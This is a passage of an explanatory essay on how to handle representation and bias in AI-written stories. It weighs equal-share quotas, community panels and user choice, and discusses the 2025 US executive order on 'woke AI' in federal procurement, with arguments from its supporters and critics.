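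Dimgba and colleagues prefer to give each group an equal share, because this gives under-represented groups visibility and does not reproduce historical inequality. But the shares depend on how researchers divide people into groups. With four ethnic groups, each gets 25 per cent. If researchers split "Asian and Pacific Islander" into two groups, each of the five gets 20 per cent, so the same people now get 40 per cent in total instead of 25. Plots are even harder to count, since a story about a woman who leaves her job to paint could be one plot or two.

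Members of the group could decide instead. They can recognise errors that outsiders miss, as the readers in India did, and they bear the consequences of a bad portrayal. However, they may disagree with one another. Many Black women value the image of strength that others find exhausting, and a panel of ten could not speak for all of them.

Users know best what a story is for, but they can ask only for what comes to mind, and some may want a demeaning story. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that when a request leaves too much open, a model could ask a follow-up question or offer several versions. For example, a chatbot could give a pupil four one-line outlines and write the one the pupil picks. The developer would still influence which outlines appeared, but the pupil would see that the story could be written in more than one way.

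Peter and colleagues face a similar difficulty, but they start from the goal of keeping valuable ideas from disappearing. They want to do this without bringing back harmful ideas, and they acknowledge that somebody has to decide which ideas are valuable and which are harmful.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government took a different approach on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and historically accurate when users want facts, and that are neutral, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order counts the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI. One of its examples, evidently a reference to Gemini, is a model that changed the race or sex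 of popes, founding fathers and Vikings in pictures.

In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write the order's two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. The rules cover only what the government buys, but a company may prefer to build one model for both the government and the public.

The order treats developers who deliberately adjust a model's output as the main threat to neutrality, whereas Bonil and colleagues think the unadjusted output already carries a point of view, taken from the text that people have written. The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" ideological judgements. It would therefore probably allow a pattern like Ana's, which may have arisen unintentionally, but it might not allow a deliberate attempt to give Black heroines more varied lives.

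Supporters can reasonably say that a public agency should not pay for hidden adjustments, and that the Gemini pictures were false whatever their purpose. The order permits such judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them, so a developer who openly offered a choice of plots might comply. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argue that the government is using its purchasing power to impose its own views, and that companies will abandon useful work to reduce bias.

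The order's demand for historical accuracy is fairly clear when a user asks for a picture of the founding fathers, but it gives much less guidance for a story about an invented woman, because no historical record determines whether she should fight racism or paint boats.
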